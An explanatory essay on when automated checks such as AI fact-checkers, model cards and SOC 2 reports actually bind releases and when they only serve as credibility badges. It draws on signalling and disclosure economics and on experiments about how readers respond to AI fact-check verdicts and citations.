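# When automated verification serves as a credibility signal instead of a check

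## What makes a check binding

Automated verification uses software to compare a piece of work with a stated standard. Publishers run it on articles, AI developers on their models, and companies on their own security arrangements. Many also advertise it, because readers and customers can rarely inspect the work themselves and must rely on signs that someone else has. The same procedure can therefore govern what an organisation releases and persuade outsiders to trust the release, but it may do one without the other.

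In a hypothetical case, a regional news site has an article on water prices ready for the evening. According to the article, the local utility raised household bills by 40% last year, and the mayor called the rise "indefensible". The site's AI fact-checker finds that the utility's published tariff shows a rise of 14%, finds no record of the mayor's remark, and returns a fail. The editor has a six o'clock slot to fill and publishes the article unchanged. The site's page template prints "AI fact-checked" under every headline, including this one. The label is true because an AI did check the facts, but it could mislead a reader into thinking that the facts held up, when neither claim passed the check.

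The procedure that compared the article with public sources is a *check*, and its result is the *verdict*. The words under the headline are a *badge*, which is any public mark, label, score or certificate that shows outsiders an item was checked. Six steps lead from choosing a test to the harm a misleading badge can do, and they are the same for an article, an AI model or a company's security controls.

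1. Somebody chooses the standard. The site decided that factual claims must match a public source. It could have settled for correct spelling of names.
2. Somebody runs the check, on one version of the item and with one set of sources.
3. The check returns a verdict: pass, fail or a score.
4. Somebody decides whether to release the item. A decision to go ahead despite a failing verdict is an *override*, and the editor made one without writing it down.
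5. The organisation shows the public a badge.
6. If the badge misleads, there is a consequence or there is none. A correction, a loss of readers or a fine would count. The water article will probably bring nothing, unless a reader looks up the tariff.

In April 2026, Tyler Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* examined The Wire by Acutus, an anonymous news site whose articles were almost all machine-written. Anyone could read the site's records of its own AI editorial review. The reviewer's overall status was "needs_revision" on 42 of 94 stories, and the site had published all 42. Fact-checking was only one of five parts of the review, which also covered house style, so the status does not prove that all 42 stories contained factual errors. Somebody may also have repaired a story without updating its status, but the timestamps make careful repair unlikely. In the median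 story, 44 seconds passed between the first resolved issue and the last, and the click to publish came a median of ten seconds after that. Meanwhile, the operators claimed a "strict zero-hallucination editorial standard" in a file meant for AI systems that read the site.

### Binding and advisory checks

A check is *binding* if a failing verdict stops or changes the release unless a named person overrides it on the record. It is *advisory* if the verdict informs the decision but does not by itself stop anything.

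Overrides are allowed because checkers make mistakes. If a checker fails a quote from the mayor because the meeting was never put online, an editor who heard the mayor say it has a good reason to publish anyway. The check stays binding as long as the editor's name and reason are kept on file, so that a colleague or regulator can ask about them later.

Badges also differ in the information they give. A *process label*, such as "AI fact-checked", shows that a check took place but omits the result. An *outcome label* gives the verdict and the standard, for instance "9 of 11 factual claims match a public source". Process claims are easy and natural to make. In Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists*, the founder of the site RuntimeWire describes a system that "researched, drafted, edited, and fact-checked the story". The fact-check may have been excellent, but the description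 doesn't include its result.

To find out whether a check does any work, one can ask a counterfactual question: would a failing verdict have changed what the organisation released, or what it told the public? Write $r(v)$ for what the organisation releases when the verdict is $v$, and $b(v)$ for what it tells the public. The check is inert when

$$r(\text{pass}) = r(\text{fail}) \quad \text{and} \quad b(\text{pass}) = b(\text{fail}).$$

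Both equations hold for the water article. If either did not, the check would matter to someone. If the site withheld every article that failed, the label "AI fact-checked" would be informative even without a verdict, because failing articles would never reach the reader. How informative it was would depend on how often the checker errs and how common bad articles are. If the site instead published every article with its verdict, the check would not block any of them, but readers could use the verdicts to protect themselves. In either case, a cosmetic revision that leaves the 40% intact does not count as a change to the article.

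Nobody can observe what happens to a single article both when it passes and when it fails, so people have to judge from records whether a check is binding. Past fails are the best evidence. At Acutus, 42 articles failed and all 42 were published, which makes it very hard to believe that the overall status held anything back. A record with no fails is harder to interpret. Writers who know about the check may correct their copy in advance, in which case the check is effective even though it never returns a fail. The standard may also be so low that everything passes. Or the editor may rerun the checker until it returns a pass, in which case the check blocks nothing. This is possible because AI models can give different answers to the same question.

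An advisory check is honest if the organisation describes it as advisory. Had the site written "our editors see an AI report on each article and make their own decision", readers would have known that the editor could overrule the check. An advisory check may well be better than a binding one when the checker errs often or the standard calls for judgement. It can also partly pass the counterfactual test, since an editor who is free to ignore fails may still act on most of them. The problem with the water article is its label, which readers can easily mistake for a promise that the editor never made.

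### Four faults that look alike

When a bad item has a badge, people naturally complain that "the check failed", which can mean any of four different faults. Fixing one does little for the others.

A *weak check* runs as described but gets the answer wrong. It may return a *false pass*, a passing verdict on an item that does not meet the standard, or a *false alarm*, a failing verdict on an item that does. In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, began putting claims to the major chatbots just before publishing its own findings on those claims, and it counted 39 major errors in five months. In one false pass, most of the models it asked accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken aircraft window as real. The count is hard to turn into an error rate without the number of questions, but it is enough to rule out treating such a model as a dependable checker of breaking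 news. *The future of fact checking is lies, I guess*, a post on Aphyr's personal blog, describes a false alarm. Factually, an AI fact-checking site, cast doubt on reports that a federal agent had shot a Chicago pastor in the head with a pepper ball, although news outlets had covered the event widely and there was video.

A check with the *wrong scope* correctly answers a question other than the one its audience cares about. If the news site's software tested only whether each figure had a link beside it, the 40% would pass as soon as somebody linked it to a blog that repeated the mistake. Whether a check is weak or has the wrong scope can be disputed. Factually's summaries carry a disclaimer that the findings rest on "the available materials supplied for review", so a verdict that is wrong about the world may still be right about those documents. Aphyr rejects this defence because Factually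 picks the documents itself, and choosing sources is part of checking facts. That seems correct. A limited scope excuses a checker only when somebody else set the limit and the reader knows about it.

The fault in the water article is an *ignored verdict*. The checker was right, but it had no authority over the release, and the editor published anyway. A more accurate checker would not have helped, and it would have made the editor's position worse, since the site would have had even better grounds for knowing that the article was wrong.

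An *invented verdict* has no check behind it. A site might print "9 of 11 claims match a public source" on an article that no software ever checked. Outcome labels are as easy to fabricate as any other text. Inventing a verdict is closer to forgery than to neglect. Unlike an ignored verdict, which appears in the files as a fail that nobody acted on, an invented one appears as a result with no sign of a test.

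One fault can cause another. An editor who has seen a hundred false alarms learns to click past the warning, and will click past a correct one too. Before blaming the editor for ignoring a warning, it is worth checking how accurate the earlier ones were.

### Verdicts inside longer documents

Outside journalism, the verdict usually reaches the public as part of a report. AI developers test their models with *evaluations*, which are structured tests of a model's abilities, behaviour or safety. They publish the results in a *model card* or *system card*, which also describes the intended use and risks of a model or of a product built on one. For company security, the common document is the *SOC 2 report*, in which an accountant gives an opinion on whether a company's controls, such as rules on who may open customer data, meet set criteria. A Type I report covers the controls on one date, and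 a Type II report covers a period.

These documents don't bind anyone on their own. A developer can publish a poor safety score for a model already on sale, and a SOC 2 report constrains a vendor mainly when customers refuse to buy without a clean one. The same six steps appear in the fact-check labels on the AI-written encyclopedia Grokipedia, the tests that preceded The Washington Post's AI-made podcasts, and the allegations about compliance reports from the software company Delve.

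### Why organisations keep checks that change nothing

An organisation may benefit from running a check even if it ignores the result. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that many organisations have elaborate formal structures (departments, programmes, written procedures) that bear little relation to how the work gets done. Organisations adopt these structures because laws, professions and public opinion have made them the marks of a proper organisation. Adopting them brings legitimacy, and with it money and protection from blame, whether or not the work improves. One of the paper's examples is close to an AI fact-check. Firms commission econometric analyses that "no one may read, understand, or believe", but that still reassure investors before a plan goes ahead and give managers a defence if it fails.

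Meyer and Rowan also explain why organisations that acquire a check keep it away from decisions. Rules that win outside approval are general, but daily work is full of exceptions, so enforcing the rules strictly would keep interrupting the work and create a public record of the organisation's shortcomings. Organisations avoid this through what Meyer and Rowan call *decoupling*, in which they keep the formal structure while people do the work as practical needs require. Outsiders expect inspection, but it can uncover things that would damage an organisation's standing, so organisations keep it and make it ceremonial. Accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often go along because they are more comfortable taking a credential at face value than investigating it.

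The editor of the water article need not be a cynic. Meyer and Rowan hold that the confidence such ceremonies create is "in no way fraudulent", and that people inside often work hard to make things turn out well regardless. Their paper is theoretical. It offers propositions and suggests ways to test them, and takes many of its examples from schools and hospitals. It also suggests that ceremony should flourish where quality is hard to inspect. Buyers can inspect a car and reject it, but almost nobody can inspect an education that way. Most readers have a similar difficulty with the accuracy of an article or the safety of an AI model.

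In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, described an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s. Auditing spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment, and Power traced this growth to political demands rather than to any proof that audits worked. Bogdanor's *In checking, we trust* summarizes the book as concluding that this auditing was unlikely to bring more transparency or more democracy. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses three objections to the thesis. One is that the original work tended to "sample on the dependent variable", or choose cases because they already showed the effect. Such cases can establish that hollow checks exist and how they operate, but not how common they are, and a collection of scandals over AI labels has the same limitation.

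Still, a hollow routine can gain force later because outsiders hold the organisation to it. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, argue that many governments ratify human rights treaties as window dressing, and that their practice sometimes gets worse afterwards. But they also argue that the growing legitimacy of human rights gives campaigners outside government a means of pressure, which does improve what states do. Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment*, studied banks that adopted the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard on the social and environmental risks of large projects. In their account, the stories that banks and their critics tell about the standard can move a bank from formal adoption towards real practice.

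If the same holds for automated checks, a publisher that advertises one may later find it harder to ignore a fail. But the treaty case depends on organised campaigners and a public text they can compare conduct with. Acutus had a critic of that kind in Johnston, and the exposure had some effect. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the site was still online but had published nothing since the story broke. It had attracted almost no readers, so its operators lost little by stopping. Johnston could compare verdicts with published stories only because the operators had left the review database open, and a process label would have provided no verdicts to compare.

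## How much a badge tells its reader

A reader who sees only a process label can't inspect the verdicts, but can still work out how much confidence the label deserves given three numbers: the share of items that meet the standard before checking, the chance that a sound item gets the label, and the chance that an unsound item gets it. The last two depend on the checker's accuracy and on what the organisation does with items that fail.

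### The calculation

Write $p$ for the share of items that are sound, $b_S$ for the chance that a sound item gets the badge, and $b_U$ for the chance that an unsound one does. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{badge}) = \frac{p\,b_S}{p\,b_S + (1-p)\,b_U}.$$

The numerator is the share of all items that are both sound and badged, and the denominator is the share that have the badge at all. In terms of odds, the same rule is

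$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{badge})}{P(\text{unsound} \mid \text{badge})} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b_S}{b_U}.$$

The reader starts with odds of $p/(1-p)$, and the badge multiplies them by $b_S/b_U$. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is. A badge is neutral when $b_S = b_U$, and then it leaves the reader's odds unchanged, no matter how good the checker is.

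Suppose a publisher produces 1,000 articles, of which 800 are sound. Its checker passes 95% of the sound articles and 30% of the unsound ones. If only articles that pass earn the badge, 760 sound articles and 60 unsound ones receive it. About 93% of badged articles are then sound, compared with 80% of all articles and about 22% of those without the badge.

Now let the editors override a fraction $o$ of the fails, chosen without regard to whether the article is sound, and print the badge anyway. Then

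$$b_S = 0.95 + 0.05\,o, \qquad b_U = 0.30 + 0.70\,o.$$

With $o = 0.8$, 792 sound articles and 172 unsound ones get the badge, and the chance that a badged article is sound falls to about 82%. With $o = 1$, that chance is 80%, the same as with no badge. The checker is equally accurate in all these cases. Acutus published every story that its reviewer had marked as needing revision, so its $o$ was 1.

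Overrides do this damage because they are indiscriminate. An editor who overrode all 40 false alarms and nothing else would give the badge to all 800 sound articles and 60 unsound ones, and the share of badged articles that are sound would stay at 93%. A count of overrides is therefore hard to interpret unless someone recorded the reasons for them.

Rerunning the checker has a similar effect to overriding it, even though every badge still rests on a real pass. Suppose the editor runs the checker up to five times on each article and awards the badge if any run passes, and that errors in different runs are independent. An unsound article fails all five runs with probability $0.7^5$, or about 17%, so it gets the badge 83% of the time. A sound article almost always gets it. The chance that a badged article is sound is then about 83%, compared with 93% when the checker is run once and 89% when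 one rerun is allowed.

| Rule for the badge | Sound articles with badge (of 800) | Unsound articles with badge (of 200) | Chance that a badged article is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, passes only | 760 | 60 | 93% |
| One run, 80% of fails overridden | 792 | 172 | 82% |
| One run, all fails overridden | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Up to five runs, any pass counts | 800 | 166 | 83% |
| Two runs, both must pass | 722 | 18 | 98% |

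Independent verdicts are the worst case for the reader. A checker that passes a false claim because its only source repeats the mistake will probably pass it every time, and a checker that reliably catches a mistake will fail the article every time. If verdicts are perfectly repeatable, reruns change nothing and the figure stays at 93%. Real AI checkers presumably fall between full independence and perfect repeatability. Repetition can also help the reader if the publisher counts every run. Requiring two passes out of two raises the figure to 98%, but it withholds the badge from almost 10% of sound articles.

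The share of a site's articles that are sound, $p$, matters as much as the checker. If only half are sound, an article with the strict passes-only badge has a 76% chance of being sound. If only a fifth are, the chance is 44%. A seal that is easy to get may even attract worse applicants than average, which would lower $p$. These are the chances the badge justifies believing in, but experiments are needed to find out what readers actually believe.

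### Why the badge must cost the unsound more

Outsiders rarely know how often an organisation overrides failed checks or reruns its checks. They may still be able to trust a badge if sellers with unsound work wouldn't find it worth the trouble to get one.

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked this out for education. An employer cannot observe how productive applicants are before hiring them, but can see how much education they have. In his example, some applicants produce 1 and others produce 2, and education does not change what anyone produces. A level $y$ of education costs the less productive applicants $y$ and the more productive ones $y/2$, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least some level $y^*$ and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants do not bother if $1 > 2 - y^*$, and the more productive ones study if $2 - y^*/2 > 1$.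 Both conditions hold when

$$1 < y^* < 2,$$

and the credential then separates the two groups perfectly. If education cost everyone the same, all applicants would make the same choice and the credential would reveal nothing.

The same reasoning shows what is wrong with cheap reruns. Suppose a badge is worth $G$ to a seller who knows whether the item is sound, and each run of the checker above costs $k$. One run earns the seller of a sound item $0.95G$ on average, and the seller of an unsound item $0.30G$. The unsound seller gives up if

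$$0.30\,G < k < 0.95\,G,$$

while the sound seller carries on. For a badge worth $100, the price of a run would have to be between $30 and $95. Running an AI model over an article usually costs far less than that, so both sellers can afford to keep trying until they get a pass.

An unrecorded override is even easier for an editor, and equally easy whether the article is right or wrong. Recording the editor's name changes this, because the editor will mostly have to answer for the overrides that turn out badly. Making a signal harder or more expensive to obtain doesn't by itself make it more informative. In Spence's model, raising $y^*$ within the range above doesn't improve the sorting and only uses up more of the applicants' resources. Likewise, an expensive certificate doesn't set a careful company apart if a careless competitor could get it for the same price.

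### When silence is bad news

Readers can also learn from what a seller leaves out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may say as little as he likes, but cannot lie. If he says nothing, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". Since buyers will reason this way, the seller does best to disclose the exact number. Economists call this *unravelling*. Sellers with the best products disclose to stand out, which lowers the average quality among those who stay silent, so the next best disclose too.

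On this reasoning, if a publisher could print "9 of 11 claims match a public source" but prints "AI fact-checked" instead, readers should assume the worst that the label allows, which is that the article failed the check. A ban on lying does not prevent this because the label is true, so only readers' suspicion can discourage it.

Milgrom reaches the same result in what he calls a persuasion game, in which a salesman may conceal facts from a buyer but not misstate them. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes the worst about anything withheld, so the salesman discloses everything relevant. This result requires that the buyer be able to detect when something is missing. Milgrom points out that the buyer can then, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Nobody can verify that statement for a checker that leaves no public log, so a reader who sees one pass cannot tell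 whether it came from the first run or the fifth.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only $k$ of the seller's $N$ results. In the equilibrium he describes, the seller reports the best $k$, and the buyer assumes that every other result is no better than the worst one reported. If an AI developer ran 20 comparable safety tests and published five, a customer should assume that the other fifteen scores were no higher than the lowest published score. The customer can make this inference only if they know that the developer ran 20 tests.

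A seller's silence is also weaker evidence of a fault when the seller may have nothing to report. In the example above, suppose that only half of all publishers run the checker, and that they print the verdict only when it is a pass. Most articles without a verdict then come from publishers that never ran the checker, and readers cannot tell these articles from the ones that failed. An article without a verdict is sound with probability 71%, not far below the starting 80%. If readers knew that every publisher ran the checker, the probability would be 22%.

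Another condition is that buyers agree on what counts as better. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, study products with several attributes that buyers weigh differently. They find cases in which a firm may choose not to disclose its quality, whether high or low, even though disclosure is free. AI models also have many attributes, and a customer who wants few refusals may prefer a different safety score from one who wants strict limits.

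Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, reviewed evidence mainly from healthcare, education and finance, and concluded that unravelling often does not happen in real markets. This is a reason to be careful with the argument from silence, which describes what a fully rational and well-informed reader could infer. A publisher whose readers are neither can say little without losing anything.

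Grossman argues that when quality is too costly to describe or verify, a seller can offer a warranty against something both sides will be able to observe later, such as a breakdown. A buyer with a warranty that covers all losses does not need to know the quality, and should distrust a seller who offers less. A software vendor could promise to cover a customer's losses from a security breach. However, Grossman's main argument assumes that the buyer cannot affect the chance of a breakdown, which is doubtful for security because customers can make a breach more likely by choosing weak passwords.

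### What a certifier gains by revealing little

In the cases so far, the seller has controlled what buyers learn. A separate company that does the checking has its own reasons to reveal more or less. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that in some markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and that it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

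In the extreme case, a certificate tells buyers nothing. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) restates the argument in a simple form, sketched roughly here with round numbers. Suppose buyers would pay $80 for an average item and nothing for one they believe is worthless. A certifier sells certificates for $80 without testing anything. Buyers assume that any item without a certificate is worthless, so its seller earns nothing, while a seller with a certificate can charge $80. All sellers therefore buy one, except those who are certain their item is worthless, and their absence confirms the buyers' suspicion. The certifier takes the whole $80, and buyers know no more about certified items than before. The same suspicion of silence that forces Grossman's seller to disclose makes these sellers pay for an uninformative certificate.

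Celik and Strausz then let the certifier choose how much to test, in a market where sellers only partly know their own quality. The certifier can reveal what sellers already know by offering certificates at different prices and letting buyers see which one each seller picks. It can also produce new information by testing. A profit-maximising monopolist reveals as much of the sellers' own knowledge as it can but limits testing, even when tests cost it nothing. It does so because accurate tests are worth most to sellers who are likely to pass. If the certificate meant for weak sellers came with an accurate test, strong sellers would be tempted to buy that one instead, and the certifier would have to leave them more profit to prevent it. In the paper's running example, the certifier sells no test results. The result depends on a fee that does not vary with the verdict.

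In this model, cheap testing need not lead to thorough certificates, which matters for automated checks because people may expect that it will. But the model describes a single certifier with many clients, which is closer to a compliance vendor than to a newspaper that labels its own articles. Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation.

Certifiers have a more useful role in other models. In Albano and Lizzeri's *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (2001), sellers choose how good to make their products. The certifier gives buyers better information, so sellers have more reason to invest in quality, although quality stays below the level that full information would produce. Harbaugh and Rasmusen argue in *Coarse Grades* that a plain pass or fail can inform the public more than an exact score, because sellers with middling results will join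 a scheme that does not publish their number. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label for home products shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the exact figure. A pass mark without a score therefore does not prove that a certifier is hiding something, and it is informative if products that miss the standard cannot carry it.

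### Badges that track quality in npm

In *Adding Sparkle to Social Coding*, Trockman, Zhou and colleagues (2018) measured how well badges match quality in npm, a public repository of JavaScript packages. Maintainers often put badges on a package's front page. Some display the current result of an automated service, such as whether the latest version builds without errors or how much of the code the tests cover. Others are fixed statements, such as an invitation to contribute. The researchers examined the July 2017 versions and histories of 294,941 packages and found at least one badge on 46% of them.

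They found no test code in 39.3% of the packages, but 93.5% of packages with a quality-assurance badge had tests. The badge therefore raised the odds that a package had tests from about 1.5 to about 14. By Bayes' rule, this means packages with tests were about nine times as likely to carry the badge as packages without tests, a higher ratio than the hypothetical fact-checker's ratio of about three. After controlling for other visible signs such as popularity, the researchers estimated that the odds of having tests were 18 times as high for packages with the badge as for those without it. The badge was a weaker guide to how thorough the tests were. Among packages with tests, those with the badge had test suites only 18.3% larger.

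The link is partly mechanical, since a badge for test coverage makes little sense on a package without tests. Having tests also doesn't make code sound. The results for other qualities were weaker. Packages with a badge from a service that tracks outdated dependencies had 27% higher odds of having only current ones, but packages with purely informational badges also had 17% higher odds. The researchers suspect that maintainers often add badges during a general clean-up. After the first badge appeared, packages became more up to date by a factor of about 2.5 on average and then slipped back. They slipped about 80% more slowly if the badge came from a tracking service.

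Badges that advertised support were less reliable signals, since packages with them took 30.2% longer to close reported issues, other things equal. That estimate comes from 826 packages, and the measure may miss help that maintainers gave in chat rooms. Still, the overall pattern fits signalling theory, because badges tied to a live test were generally more reliable than those anyone could paste in.

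Another advantage of a live badge over a printed one is that the service updates it. A package that stops passing can display a fail without any decision by the maintainer, who would have to remove the badge to hide it. Only 11% of packages ever removed a badge permanently. But the study recorded only whether a badge was present, not its value, so it cannot show how much more a reader learns from a pass than from a fail. It also cannot separate the effect of a badge from that of the tool behind it, or establish that either caused the improvements.

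In a survey, project maintainers, who display badges, trusted them more than the outside contributors who read them. Of the 32 maintainers who responded, 88% regarded the presence of badges as a sign of quality, compared with 53% of the 57 contributors.

### Buyers who only need the certificate

In all these models, buyers want a badge because they can learn something about quality from it, but many buyers require one for a different reason. Dranove and Jin note that many American insurers refuse to pay for services at hospitals without a credential, so a hospital needs one whether or not anyone learns anything from it. A company may require a SOC 2 report from every software vendor, and the employee who collects the reports may only have to show that each vendor sent one.

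Spence comes close to this case with a second kind of equilibrium. Suppose 20% of applicants are of the less productive type, and the employer assumes anyone without the credential is one of them. Applicants without it earn 1, and those with it earn the average productivity, 1.8. As long as the credential costs less than 0.8, everybody gets it, so it no longer distinguishes anyone. Spence concludes that employers can go on demanding an uninformative credential. The employer is still trying to judge quality, though, and has beliefs that experience could correct, whereas a buyer who is following a procedure doesn't need any beliefs about quality.

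Suppose 1,000 software products have the same figures as the articles in the fact-checking example. A careful buyer who stands to lose nine times as much from an unsound product as they would gain from a sound one should buy only if the chance of soundness is above 90%. A procedural buyer needs only the certificate. If the seller badges only passes, 820 products carry the badge, each with a 93% chance of being sound, and both kinds of buyer will accept them. If the seller also overrides 80% of fails, 964 products carry the badge, but the chance of soundness falls to 82% and only procedural buyers will accept them. With demand in proportion to each group's size, the seller sells more by overriding fails once procedural buyers make up more than about 85% of the market. This assumes that careful buyers know about the overrides. If they do not, the seller sells more by overriding whatever the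 mix of buyers, at least until the unsound products start to fail.

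## How people respond to verification labels

A careful reader would give little weight to the words "AI fact-checked" without knowing what the publisher does with articles that fail. Hardly any researchers have tested whether real readers are this careful, which would require showing the label to some people and not to others. Most of the experiments that seem to answer the question showed people a verdict, such as "false", or a notice that AI had written the text, and neither is a process label.

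Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC page. For about half of them, the article ended with a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated it. These readers rated its accuracy 0.163 points lower on a five-point scale, though the notice had no clear effect on their support for the policy. The drop was smaller among people who had first read a short text about generative AI. These results don't show that an "AI fact-checked" label also lowers trust, because the notice named AI as the author, whereas a fact-check label means that AI checked an article that a person may have written.

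### Readers follow wrong verdicts too

Verdicts have a large effect on readers' trust. In two experiments reported in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) asked 705 American adults to rate their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. Participants then questioned an AI chatbot about each headline and rated it again. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search and had to open with a verdict of True, False or Unverifiable. One chatbot drew on left-leaning news outlets and the other on right-leaning ones. Participants used both in the first experiment and chose one in the second. On average, trust changed as follows.

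| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, study 1 | Change in trust, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Labeling a true headline false lowered readers' trust in it about as much as labeling it true raised their trust. This can be reasonable, because a reader who cannot tell which verdicts are wrong does best to follow all of them. Depending on the chatbot and the study, the verdict was correct for 80% to 91% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones. If a checker is right 85% of the time on both kinds, then by Bayes' rule its verdict should multiply a reader's odds that the headline is what the checker says it is by about 5.7.

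Participants partly resisted false passes. When the chatbot called a false headline true, the headline gained at most about half as much trust as a true headline with the same verdict, even though false headlines started lower and had more room to rise. Since the verdict was the same, something else must have caused the difference. Participants may have already known something about the story or noticed that the chatbot's evidence was thin.

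Political distance between the participant and the chatbot mattered little. It made a difference mainly when the headline was also far from the participant's politics, and then only for true headlines. The numbers call for some caution because nobody rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot in between, so part of each change may come from being asked again. The researchers also did not assign wrong verdicts at random, and headlines that a chatbot gets wrong may differ from the rest.

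An older experiment gave a more discouraging result with a much weaker checker. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, a system from 2023. It rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it confirmed only three of the 20 true ones, called four false and was unsure about the other 13.

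The researchers measured *discernment*, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones. ChatGPT's fact-checks did not improve it. Among participants who had to view them, discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower than in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points. This gap is weak evidence about whether readers prefer human checkers, because ChatGPT's fact-checks gave so little useful information about true headlines.

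When ChatGPT wrongly labeled a true headline false, belief in the headline fell by 12.75 points. When its verdict on a false headline was "unsure", belief rose by 9.12 points. Of the 15 headlines with an "unsure" verdict, 13 were true, so a reader who knew this would have been right to raise their belief in all 15, including the two that were false. Participants had no way to know it, and may have taken phrases such as "It is possible that" as mild support. An "unsure" verdict can be evidence for or against a headline, depending on when the checker tends to give it. In the experiments with GPT-5.1, it usually lowered trust.

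### Does it matter that the checker is an AI?

People can still learn from a fact-check when they know that AI was involved. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three online experiments, with 3,978 participants in total, that presented fact-checks as either human-written or AI-assisted. Reading the fact-checks improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones under both descriptions, even among participants who had no favourable view of AI beforehand. In some cases, Republicans saw less political bias in a fact-check when they knew that AI had played a part. Together with DeVerna and colleagues' study, this suggests that the poor result for ChatGPT 3.5 had more to do with the quality of its verdicts than with people knowing that they came from ChatGPT.

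Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, explain why people might trust AI and human fact-checkers about equally. Their 291 American participants saw simulated social media posts with a label from one kind of checker or the other. The label came with contradicting evidence, a remark about suspicious wording, or no explanation. Participants who thought machines were more objective and precise than people trusted the AI more, and those who thought machines lack human judgement trusted it less. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, the two beliefs offset each other. With only about 145 people for each kind of checker, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Participants also preferred some explanation to none. Every label marked the post as false, with or without an explanation,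 so this experiment too tested verdicts.

Averages can also hide differences between groups. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain, who saw posts with an AI fact-check, a human one or none. The AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than the human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and paid more attention to the reputation of the news source. The posts came from the news of 2020 and 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so attitudes may have changed since.

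The name of the AI can also affect how people respond to a fact-check. Users of the social network X can ask its chatbot Grok, or the account of the AI search company Perplexity, whether a post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted more than 1.5 million such requests in English between February and September 2025. In their survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks from these systems made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

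It is harder to establish how much these verdicts should influence people. In a sample of 100 posts, 54.5% of Grok's ratings and 57.7% of Perplexity's agreed with those of human fact-checkers, who agreed with one another 64% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites figures from the same project for 188 posts, on which the Grok-3 model agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the three professionals agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Grok came close to the human standard on these posts, but that standard is loose because the professionals often disagreed. Disagreements between the two AI systems are more informative, because when one called a claim true and the other called it false, at least one was wrong. This happened on 13.6% of the posts that both rated. A reader told only that "AI" had checked such a post would not know that a different AI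 had reached the opposite conclusion.

Wack and Warren also asked 1,000 American adults how often they thought Grok answers "true". The median answer was 45% to 54%. Grok answered "true" for 51.4% of the posts in their sample, which consisted of 19,042 posts from early 2026 on which it gave a clear verdict. People therefore do not seem to assume that Grok approves everything. But 45% to 54% was the middle of seven ranges, and someone with no idea would probably guess the middle one too.

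### Citations that few people check

Citations are closer to a process label than verdicts are. A citation number after a sentence suggests that a source supports it, but doesn't establish that anyone compared the two. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citations affect trust. Each of 303 participants asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Mean trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase from none to one was statistically clear, but the increase from one to five was not.

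For some of the participants who saw citations, the researchers replaced the links with random ones taken from other people's questions. In their regression, having citations raised trust by 0.394 points and making them random lowered it by 0.268, for a net gain of about 0.13. The drop is doubtful evidence that readers partly see through bad citations, because participants could see a link's address only by moving the mouse over its number, and they did so for just 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. For the other answers, a random citation looked exactly like a relevant one. The few participants who looked cannot account for most of the drop, since their mean rating for answers with random citations was still 7.55. Chance differences between the groups are a likelier cause, especially because the analysis treats each person's ten ratings as independent. The overall finding that visible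 citation numbers raised trust by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale is safer.

Even the "valid" citations were not sources ChatGPT had used to produce its answers. The researchers ran a web search on each finished answer and attached the top results. The citations therefore raised trust even though they did not come from any check of the answer against those pages.

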